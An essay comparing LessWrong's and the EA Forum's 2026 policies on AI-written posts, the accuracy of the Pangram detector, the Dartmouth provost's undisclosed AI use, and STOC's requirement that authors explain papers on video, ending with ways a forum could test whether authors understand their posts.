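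At one minute per 50 words, a 1,500-word post would take at least half an hour. Most people can read 50 words in about 12 seconds, so a minute allows several readings and some editing. But nobody could check how long an author had spent, and time spent changing adjectives would count as much as time spent looking for a flaw. In the comments, one user worried that somebody could meet the standard by typing a vague prompt and proofreading the resulting essay. Another replied that such an essay would almost certainly fail anyway, because it would sound like a language model.

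When LessWrong's moderators replaced the policy in March 2026, they wrote that its clause about style had made it a "de-facto ban" on using models. They said they had enforced it fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones. An author could break the rule by leaving a model's style unchanged, even after spending hours checking the draft, and could comply by disguising the style without checking anything.

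The moderators kept an unusual part of the 2025 policy that addresses AI agents trying to post for themselves. An agent needs a human collaborator who puts substantial thought into the post and vouches for it. The only exception is for an agent that has little-known information and good reason to believe that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

### What LessWrong's authors have to mark

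The moderators based the new rule on TsviBT's argument about testimony. They imagined a reader asking why an author is so confident of a claim, and the author having to admit that a model wrote the sentence and that they aren't so confident after all. LessWrong now counts three kinds of text as "LLM output":

- text that a model wrote entirely
- text that a person wrote and a model then substantially revised
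- text that a model wrote and a person then revised

Authors must put all model-written text in a block whose header names the model, or in a collapsible section that contains nothing else. They don't have to mark code, light edits, or facts and arguments they found with a model's help, as long as they wrote the sentences themselves. If they borrow the model's language, the text no longer counts as their own. One user called this standard unworkable, because anyone who discusses ideas with models will pick up their terms. A moderator explained that it applied to whole phrases rather than single terms, and urged people to talk to models a lot.

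To enforce the rule, LessWrong runs an AI-text detector on everything outside the marked blocks and automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold. The moderators extended this automatic rejection from new users to established ones and said they would lower the threshold. New users can submit a post made up mostly of marked blocks, but the moderators will probably reject it.

The blocks are deliberately hard to notice. Their text has a slightly different typeface, with a small marker at each end. The announcement included a block by Claude, and one reader was about to complain that the moderators had broken their own rule before he noticed the block. Others couldn't tell where it ended, and someone using a feed reader saw no marking at all. A moderator replied that curious readers should be able to find out within about five seconds, and that a more obtrusive block would discourage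 authors from using it. That worry is reasonable, but a reader who misses the marker will read a model's "I was surprised" as the author's own statement.

### Neel Nanda's dictated posts

Nanda dictates a rough draft, has Gemini write it up in his style, and then edits the result. He asked whether he would have to put whole posts in a block, as the rule as written seemed to require. He listed four popular interpretability posts that he had produced with substantial help from a model, and said that labelling them as AI-written would have been destructive because he expected readers to take a block as a sign of slop. He said he would have broken the rule or published on his own blog. He objected that the rule treated many kinds of help alike, however much work the author had done, and suggested letting authors choose from a range of tags.

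LessWrong's moderators rejected the tag. A reader who knows that a post is "50% AI written" still can't tell whether the author or the model wrote that something "felt off to me", and the rule was meant to keep such remarks trustworthy.

But the moderators didn't object to Nanda's posts. One moderator hadn't thought of dictation when working on the rule and considered it a completely different case. Authors don't need a block if the model only lightly edits what they dictated, but heavy editing still requires one. This moderator didn't think any of the four posts read like slop, and all of them scored zero on the site's detector.

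Another moderator offered a different test. Suppose someone asks Nanda why he is so confident of a claim in his post. The post is fine if he has no reason to fear finding that the model changed his meaning and he doesn't endorse the claim. Nanda said he hadn't understood this from the policy and suggested rewording it. He said he would be reasonably happy if the policy exempted text "written or dictated by a human", which a moderator thought sounded reasonable.

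The moderators had judged the posts by how much the model changed, whether the result looked AI-written, and whether the author could defend each claim. Nanda's posts passed all three tests, so the exchange doesn't show how the moderators would treat a post that passed some and failed others. For example, if an author had a model write a post from a full outline, then checked it until they could defend every sentence, the detector would probably still reject it. For such cases, one moderator suggested messaging the team before publishing to ask for permission to leave out the blocks.

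Asking whether the author could defend each claim is the best of these tests, because it is about responsibility rather than style, but authors usually apply it to themselves. In NickLaing's *How much of a post are you comfortable for AI to write?* (2026), a poll on the EA Forum, one commenter argued that anyone who clicks "publish" owns every word. As long as that holds, the commenter wrote, AI is "just an efficiency tool" and words are "the delivery mechanism" for the author's ideas. The commenter disclosed at the end that they had drafted this by voice with Claude. Laing asked whether they really believed those two phrases, and they replied, without AI help, "I was wrong and influenced by Claude!" People take more care over research posts than over a casual comment like this one, but the commenter had accepted full responsibility for the text and still gave up part of the claim as soon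 as somebody questioned it.

Most of the claim about authors doesn't apply to dictation, as long as the author speaks the whole argument rather than a few notes. But a model that tidies the transcript may hide contradictions in the argument before the author reads it.

More of the reader claim applies to it. The author may still supply the claims, their order and the hedges, and can defend them. But the model supplies some of the clarity, and a stranger can't tell a post that somebody dictated for half an hour from one that a model expanded from a single sentence. Readers who know Nanda's research have other reasons to trust his posts.

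### Objections from a moderator and from users

One of LessWrong's moderators dissented in part because they were more worried than the others that AI text would damage the site's culture. This moderator thinks that more than three-quarters of users would be making a mistake if they gave a model a significant part in their writing, and that the exceptions are mainly people who have written, or obviously could write, several posts with a score above 100. The moderator would also make the blocks look like quotations, so that someone skimming couldn't mistake them for the author's own text. But even this moderator was comfortable with Nanda's method, because it begins and ends with a lot of human work.

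A LessWrong user published an essay against the rule, arguing that models save time on introductions, awkward paragraphs and translation, and that nobody can say where light editing ends. In a footnote on the word "substantially", the moderators write that they will know it when they see it. The essay also predicts that honest users will give up the time savings while others cheat, so cheats will write a larger share of the posts. The user would rather let readers filter for posts without AI text and have the site record how long people spend editing.

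The complaint about vagueness is fair, since Nanda had every reason to read the rule carefully and still thought it covered him. The complaint about cheats is weaker now that the detector scans established users' posts too. A moderator pointed out that the new rule is almost strictly more permissive than the old one, because authors can publish as much AI text as they like in blocks. Recording editing time probably wouldn't work for long, because the update that introduced the blocks also let AI agents edit drafts directly, and an agent could spend an hour making small changes.

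Another user, who hoped that models would soon produce alignment research, complained that people who used them for it would have to do the research well and then persuade others to read it despite the label. A moderator answered that models couldn't yet do this research, but that answer gets weaker as models improve. Some AI-assisted authors already have loyal readers. One commenter said that posts by Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher who writes with AI, had almost always been valuable, even though a few sentences sounded like a model's. The commenter thought it would be unfair to put these posts in a box that readers ignore.

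### Why the EA Forum stopped asking authors to disclose

The EA Forum's moderators published their first policy on AI writing on 7 May 2026, requiring authors to disclose it at the top of the post. Toby Tremlett, one of the moderators, said that this was partly meant to slightly discourage AI drafting. The moderators decided against a ban because some authors find AI text very helpful and some readers don't mind it. They also decided against leaving the matter to votes, because they had seen many posts that looked worth reading but contained only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas.

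It seems to have put much of the burden on the wrong people. Authors who hadn't used AI, or had used it only for research, added notes they didn't need. One reader was tired of skipping a sentence about copy-editing at the top of post after post. Other authors published low-effort AI text under a note claiming they had substantially edited and endorsed it, and a model can easily write such a note too.

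On 3 July, the moderators stopped requiring disclosure. The site now runs every post through Pangram and either leaves it unlabelled or labels it "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators had been using Pangram privately to decide which posts needed a disclosure, and had found it "remarkably accurate". They chose broad bands to avoid depending on exact scores, and set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI writing get no label. Comments aren't labelled. Authors can dispute a label. They can also see it before they publish, which spares honest authors a surprise but lets anyone reword a draft until the label disappears.

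As of early December 2026, neither forum appears to have changed its policy since then.

Laing defended labelling by comparing it to the ingredients list on food. In the EA Forum discussion, another user replied that shoppers need the list because they can't see what is in the food, whereas readers can see every word of a post and judge it directly. That is right about the words, but readers of a forecast or a judgement also want to know how the author arrived at it, which the words may not show and Pangram's label doesn't show.

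### Bad reasoning in human words

Brad West, another EA Forum user, thought the policy used the wrong test for labeling posts. Someone could follow a model's faulty reasoning, or accept its false research findings, and avoid the label by writing the post by hand. But an author who checked all the research and reasoning would still get a label for working through many versions with a model until the wording was exactly right. Laing replied that readers can judge an argument for themselves and vote down bad research, but they can't tell whose words they are reading unless somebody tells them.

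LessWrong's moderators promoted a post about solar storms that its author had researched with the help of models. A user later showed it to an expert, who reportedly said the plasma physics was "mostly wrong". The moderator who had defended promoting the post then accepted that it contained more errors than he would have wanted, though he thought its main thesis still held and that critics were wrong to focus on the use of models. If the expert was right, neither the readers who voted nor the moderators had caught the errors, and LessWrong's rule doesn't require a warning about this kind of research.

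In *Reasoning transparency demands AI-use disclosure*, an EA Forum thread from February 2026, one participant imagined having to read 80 pages of calculations by someone whose calculator makes random errors. In theory the author has checked everything, but a reader would still want to know about the calculator. This is a good argument for disclosing AI use in research, but not in writing, since the calculator produced the results and it doesn't matter who wrote the sentences around them. Neither forum requires authors to disclose AI use in research.

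The two policies treat the common ways of working as follows:

| How the author worked | LessWrong | EA Forum |
|---|---|---|
| A model drafted the post from one line | Marked block | Probably the highest label |
| A model drafted it from a detailed outline, and the author revised it | Marked block | Depends on the wording that survives |
| The author dictated it, and a model lightly tidied it | No mark | Probably no label |
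| A model did the research, and the author wrote the post | No mark | Probably no label |
| A model criticised a draft, and the author revised it by hand | No mark | Probably no label |

### How well detectors and people recognise AI text

Labels are useful only if the detector is usually right. Ronacher (2026), in *Interpreting Pangram*, explains that the company behind Pangram trains the detector on texts known to be written by people. A model writes a new text on the same topic as each one and edits parts of the originals, so the detector also learns to recognise mixed texts. The company says Pangram wrongly flags 0.0041% of human texts and misses 0.34% of AI texts.

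Independent tests confirm that Pangram rarely flags human writing as AI-generated. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged only two of 20,100 web pages from a control period. At that rate, a forum with 500 human-written posts a month would wrongly flag one about every 20 months. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested the newer Pangram 4.1, which flagged none of the human documents and caught 96.7% of the entirely AI-generated ones.

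Pangram probably misses more AI text in practice. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) collected 105 articles from websites that others had reported for publishing AI slop. Pangram missed 31.4% of them, if all 105 were AI-generated, which the study assumed but couldn't confirm. It also missed about 29% of the AI texts in a test in languages other than English, though that matters little on English-language forums.

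Mixed texts are the hardest to classify, which is a problem for the "Partly AI-written" label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Pangram hardly ever labeled these essays AI-generated, but its error rate was much higher when "mixed" labels also counted as errors. So an author who disputes "Partly AI-written" is more likely to be right than one who disputes "~Entirely AI Written".

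The result can also depend on how much text the detector is given. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) describes being accused of using AI to write a passage of about 300 words. Pangram scored the passage as 100% AI-written, but scored the whole essay of about 5,000 words as 100% human. When he broke the passage into smaller pieces, they also scored as human. DeBoer says he never uses AI to write or edit. The forums scan whole posts, so the essay's correct score is more relevant to them than the passage's, but short posts may be more likely to be wrongly flagged.

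Ronacher observes that people who use a model as a writing assistant often find that Pangram scores their posts as 100% AI, even though the posts don't feel that way to them. The score and the author's impression can both be right, because Pangram estimates where the wording came from, while the author is thinking about the ideas. Nanda had substantial help but scored zero, presumably because enough of his own phrasing survived.

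Readers without a detector do much worse. The commenter on Mills's essay called for blind tests, then asked two AI models to review the recent ones. According to their reviews, most readers did no better than chance. People who use models a lot did better, largely because they knew telltale signs, but simply instructing a model to write as a particular character made its text much harder to spot. AI-written reviews aren't a strong source, and most of the studies used models from 2023 and 2024. But in 2025, somebody who read new submissions commented on *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* that a month or two of progress had already made AI text a lot harder to recognise.

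These results support the earlier objection that readers who recognise AI prose only when it is bad never learn that some of it is good. Nanda's four posts are a small piece of evidence for it, because many people read them and the moderators saw no sign that a model was involved. Mills answered that an author skilled enough to fool readers does no harm, but that many people publish bad AI prose without realising it and won't stop if the advice makes an exception for experts. That is a good reason to give the advice, but it doesn't show that AI prose is usually bad.

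The EA Forum could test the objection better than most sites because, between May and July, its moderators had Pangram scores that readers couldn't see. They could compare votes on high-scoring posts that carried no disclosure with votes on low-scoring posts by authors with a similar record. If the high-scoring posts did about as well, readers probably had been enjoying AI prose without knowing it. One user had already asked which post with more than 200 points contained the most AI writing. Laing, who had yet to see a brilliant AI-written post, thought that question was a good starting point.

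### What a label tells a reader about understanding

Labels help people who write their own posts. In the earlier example where half the authors use AI, perfect labels would raise the chance that a clear, unlabelled post has a worked-out idea behind it from 44% to 67%. If the detector misses 3.3% of AI-drafted posts, as Pangram 4.1 did in the November test, the chance is still 64%. If it misses 31%, the chance falls to 53%, and the labels lose more than half of that benefit.

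The label gives readers much less information about the author who gets it. In the example, it only gives them a reason to disregard the clear prose, but real readers may have reason to think worse of the author. The EA Forum's moderators say that posts written entirely by AI are overwhelmingly likely to be low-quality or off-topic. Jeff Kaufman, another user, wrote in Laing's poll that when text reads as AI-written, it's a strong sign that its author doesn't fully stand behind it. He hates writing a careful reply to an argument and then learning that the author never meant it.

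These observations describe the people who currently post such text, and labelling may change who posts it. If careful authors go back to writing by hand to avoid the label, those who still get it will be worse on average. The label will become a poor guide to quality if many good researchers accept it, which Nanda was reluctant to do. Either way, it doesn't show whether an author gave the model ten pages of notes or only a title.

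A reader who wants to know which of them wrote a labelled post can ask about one of its claims, as Laing did. But the EA Forum doesn't label comments, so the author could have a model write the answer too.

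## The Dartmouth inquiry and the STOC videos: evidence of understanding beyond prose

In autumn 2026, Dartmouth College examined a senior official's conversations with Claude, and a computer science conference made authors explain their papers on camera. Forum readers can't demand either kind of evidence from an unfamiliar author, but the two cases show what each is good for and whether a forum could use a version that takes less effort.

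### The provost's column

Santiago Schnell, a mathematical biologist from Venezuela, became Dartmouth's provost, the head of its academic affairs, in July 2025. On 9 August 2026 the Washington Post published his column "Universities are fighting AI cheating. But there's a deeper problem." According to Entrepreneur's *This Ivy League Professor Used AI to Write an Article*, Schnell thought supervised exams missed the larger question of what a degree certifies. His answer was that a degree shows a student can reason through problems independently.

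Later that month, the news site Semafor ran guest columns from major newspapers through Pangram, which classified Schnell's as entirely AI-written. The Los Angeles Times' *Dartmouth provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing* (2026) reports that Schnell said he had used ChatGPT to "refine a few arguments" and that the column came from his "own thinking". The student newspaper then tested more of his work. Clubic's *Il avait demandé à Claude si son texte trahissait l’IA*, a French account of the case, reports that nine pieces from 2026 had a median score of 96% AI. When he emailed the newspaper to explain how he used AI, Pangram classified the email as AI-written too. He replied that he had drafted it himself and then used a tool to help with the language.

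Schnell objected that detectors are biased against people who, like him, didn't grow up speaking English. Such a bias can't easily explain why his writing from before ChatGPT scored as human, since English was his second language then too. On 25 September he apologised in the student newspaper for not disclosing his use of AI. The same day, Dartmouth's president, Sian Leah Beilock, announced an inquiry.

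### What the committee found

David Kotz, a computer scientist and former provost, led a committee of four professors and a trustee. They chose to read Schnell's emails and the logs of his Dartmouth-provided Claude account rather than use AI detectors, according to Valley News' *Dartmouth provost resigns after review finds undisclosed AI use* (2026). Schnell had published at least 30 pieces since arriving, and the committee examined only a handful in the month it had.

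One was a paper in the journal ChemSystemsChem. The logs showed that Schnell had used Claude to edit the manuscript substantially, fix errors in computer code and generate figures, all of which the journal required him to disclose. He said he had relied on older instructions to authors, but the publisher had required disclosure since at least 2023. On 6 October, during the inquiry, he told the journal about ChatGPT but didn't mention Claude, IBTimes UK's *Ivy League Official Who Warned Against AI Cheating Resigns After Investigation* reports.

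The Washington Post didn't let contributors submit text that AI had created or modified, so the committee said the AI help Schnell had admitted to was a "clear violation".

The committee also looked at an article that hadn't yet been published. Schnell had shown Claude the draft and asked whether it contained "many signatures of AI writing". The version he then submitted included edits like those Claude had proposed. When the journal's editor asked about AI, Schnell said he hadn't understood that such editing required disclosure. The committee thought this understated what he had done.

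The committee cleared a fourth paper, which Schnell wrote with co-authors for the Bulletin of Mathematical Biology. It found no breach of that journal's rules and no evidence that he had used AI to edit the text.

The committee concluded that Schnell had used AI to "meaningfully alter his writing" without the disclosure publishers required, and that he "was not forthcoming" about it. He handed over his work laptop but not the logs of his personal AI accounts. He also never met the committee. According to PJ Media's conservative commentary *Dartmouth’s Provost Had AI Help, but Honesty Required His Own Contribution* (2026), committee members said he neither came at the time they requested nor proposed another. Schnell's lawyer, Andrew Miltenberg, said Schnell had no meaningful opportunity to give his side and left to avoid further distraction.

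The committee recommended no disciplinary action. Its report was dated 27 October, and the next day Beilock announced that Schnell had resigned and was leaving Dartmouth. She said the decision was his.

### What the inquiry left open

The committee found that Schnell had used AI to alter his writing and hadn't told the publishers. It didn't decide whether he understood his papers or had come up with the ideas in them, and it didn't need to, because he would have broken the disclosure rules either way.

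The inquiry also didn't settle the original dispute over how much of the column AI wrote. Pangram had attributed all of it to AI, while Schnell admitted to help with a few arguments and the grammar. The committee had logs from his Claude account at work, but he said he had used ChatGPT for the column, and he withheld his personal logs. The committee's finding about the column doesn't depend on how much ChatGPT contributed.

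The logs the committee had were much better evidence than a detector score. They recorded Schnell's requests and Claude's answers, so the committee could compare both with what he later told editors. Logs can also help an author. If the first message contains a complete manuscript, the author evidently had the argument in writing before that conversation began, though another chatbot might have supplied it.

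The logs show much less about thinking. If an author asks a model to make the third argument clearer, the request shows that a third argument existed, but the author may have thought of it on a walk or heard it from a colleague. The log also can't show whether the author understands the improved version. Motives can be unclear too. A person who asks whether a text has signs of AI writing may want to hide a model's work, or may fear that a detector will wrongly flag their own writing. A meeting might have helped clarify why someone made such a request, so the lawyer's complaint matters more for judging Schnell's motives than for establishing what he disclosed.

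Schnell described his methods more fully in a September paper about AI-text detectors. According to UA.News' *Dartmouth provost resigns after findings on AI use*, he wrote that GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1 had helped with early drafts, literature searches, editing and criticism, but that he had made the final decisions on content, sources, structure and wording. Complete logs could confirm that he had accepted some suggestions and rejected others. But the analysts in Anthropic's experiment also made the final decisions, and they mostly chose what their agent favoured.

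The committee could have better tested whether Schnell understood his paper on chemical reactions by questioning him at a whiteboard for half an hour, though this would not have shown whether he had followed the journal's rules.

### Explaining a paper on camera

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying something closer to explaining work at a whiteboard. Its programme committee gave its reasons in *Explaining the New Policies*. AI tools now let people write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. The committee expected such authors to be unable to answer basic questions about their papers, which would make for a poor conference.

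It also feared a flood of submissions. STOC had received about 800 in each of the previous two years, and ITCS, another theory conference, had just received 66% more than the year before. After long debates, the committee voted for several experiments for the June 2027 conference:

- Authors and reviewers may both use AI, and authors must disclose substantive use.
- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
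- The organisers publish every submission under its authors' names.
- At least one author must explain the paper in a video of 20 to 30 minutes.

LessWrong's rule mainly concerns who wrote the words, whereas STOC will accept a paper full of a model's words if somebody takes responsibility for it and can explain it. Requiring names on submissions supports this, because authors who submit work they don't understand risk embarrassment in front of their whole field.

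STOC's public list has 1,665 submissions even with the limit of five, more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee had expected. There might have been more without the limit. Reviewers would struggle to watch all the videos. If three people watched each one and the 99 committee members shared the work equally, each member would have 17 to 25 hours of viewing.

Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video counts as withdrawn, but reviewers may ignore the video or consult it for help with the proof. The committee expects it to be particularly useful when a reviewer suspects that a paper is AI-generated and that its authors don't understand it. The video also works partly as a deterrent, because authors can't know whether anyone will watch it.

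The speaker must be a real, visible author, although AI may help with the slides. In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that faking a video of an author would be prohibitively expensive for now, and that viewers would probably notice an author reading an AI-written script. An author could still rehearse the script, but it is hard to talk convincingly for 25 minutes about a proof you don't follow, and someone who practises enough to manage it will probably learn a good part of the proof.

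A bigger weakness is that nobody can interrupt a recording to ask questions, even though the committee was worried about authors who can't answer them. A speaker can pass quickly over a step they don't understand and record the talk again if it goes badly. The video also shows only that the speaker understands the paper, and the other authors may not.

Fortnow's main worry was that judging papers by their videos would hurt non-native English speakers and give reviewers' unconscious biases more influence. He wrote this in September, when STOC promised in its call for papers that the written submission would remain the primary object of review. The later video instructions make his worry more serious, because they let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. They also tell reviewers to ignore production quality, but that doesn't protect a hesitant speaker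 who gives a poor talk about an excellent proof.

Nobody will know for some time whether the videos work. The committee announces its decisions on 1 February 2027, and accepted authors give their talks in June. The organisers could then compare reviewers' ratings of each video with how well its author answers questions in person.

### Questioning job candidates

Departments that hire theorists have the same problem, but they have more at stake in each decision and can spend hours on each finalist. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, finds most of the written evidence they might use unreliable. Papers in his field list authors alphabetically, so it was already hard to tell who had done what. A candidate can disclose how they used AI, but once departments judge people by these disclosures, candidates will word them carefully and perhaps misleadingly. Recommendation letters used to help,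 but many now seem to be AI-generated.

Fortnow reports a proposal from a group of theory faculty that hiring committees consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, along with any number of earlier ones. Committees would also test how thoroughly candidates understand those works, for example in a "chalk talk", where candidates explain their research at a blackboard. The limit makes the test practical, since a department can question someone closely about three papers but not about 30. Fortnow thinks the proposal is a reasonable one to follow. He adds that an AI interviewer could also test this understanding, though he suspects departments would be uncomfortable using one.

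Some mathematicians have reached similar conclusions. In *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, Calegari (2026) calls OpenAI's release of more than 700 research papers in October a watershed, and notes that mathematicians have far more control over whom they hire than over AI companies. According to news.at's *Mathematik und KI*, he wants them to judge every paper as if its author had used AI, and to expect authors to explain why a result is interesting. He also thinks a 30-minute in-person conversation is enough to distinguish someone with a research vision from someone mass-producing poor results, according to the Chinese news report *芝加哥大学教授：AI 时代数学人才招聘将更看重研究愿景与表达能力* (IT之家).

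Even a few minutes of conversation may help. In Cargo Cult Science's *The 3 minute postdoc interview*, a scientist hiring junior researchers describes how often applicants with "AI experience" on paper turned out to lack basic conceptual clarity when they talked. This is one employer's impression, and a charming candidate can seem to understand more than they do. In the same Chinese report, the mathematician Steven Strogatz said that charismatic mathematicians are now in greater demand because they can explain results that AI produced. So a good explanation is evidence that a person understands a result, but much weaker evidence that they discovered it.

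### What could work on a forum

Prose, records of how an author worked, spoken explanations and public answers to questions differ in how well they would suit a research post:

| Evidence | What it costs | How to fake it | Use for a forum post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | Hours for an author writing by hand, minutes for a reader | Ask a model to write it | Always available, but weak when the author is unknown |
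| Process records | Little to save, but privacy to share and hours to read | Leave out a conversation or use another account | Optional, and mainly useful in a dispute |
| Oral explanation | Half an hour or more for the author, and as long for each viewer | Rehearse a script or generate the video | Worth it for a major result, but hard on anonymous authors |
| Answers in public | Minutes per question, but the questioner must read closely first | Have a model write the answers | Fits the comments section, and is stronger live |

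Authors can volunteer records of how they wrote a piece. In a note at the start of *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* (Loh, 2026), the mathematician Po-Shen Loh says that he typed all the prose himself and that Claude Code designed the page and generated some headings and summaries. The note links to the raw text he gave the model, so readers can see which words he supplied. Sharing that text took almost no effort, but readers still have to trust him about how he wrote it, because anyone can paste a chatbot's essay into a text file.

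The Dartmouth's *Keep your friends close, keep your AI closer* (2026) reports that Dartmouth's computing office had given similar advice in its May guidelines, which told staff to "document AI's role in your work". An author's own account is better evidence if somebody could later check it against complete logs. An employer can ask for these logs, although Dartmouth got only some of Schnell's. A forum moderator has far less power to insist on them, and few readers would want to read several hours of somebody else's conversation with Claude.

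Compulsory videos would work badly on forums. Many authors use pseudonyms and would lose their anonymity, and a 25-minute talk could take longer to watch than the post takes to read. A few minutes of unscripted audio about the weakest step in the argument would be less of a burden for everyone.

Questions suit a forum best, because readers already ask them there. But the answers have to be something a model couldn't work out from the post. Suppose a reader of the lie-detection post asks its author whether the probe would also flag wrong answers written for a quiz. She may know exactly why that matters, but a model that had read the post could also give a good answer. If the reader asks what she tried first and why she abandoned it, a model that hasn't seen her notes would have to invent an answer, which her code or a colleague might later contradict.

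Live questions are much harder to delegate, because the questioner can follow up on whatever the last answer left vague. A cheat could read a model's replies off a second screen, but would have to do it without awkward pauses. Moderators couldn't call everyone, but if 50 newcomers a month posted work with an AI label, ten-minute calls with ten of them would take under two hours, plus the time to read their posts. Authors could join by voice only, without giving their real names. An author who wants to be believed could also offer a half-hour call to any reader who has found a doubtful step.
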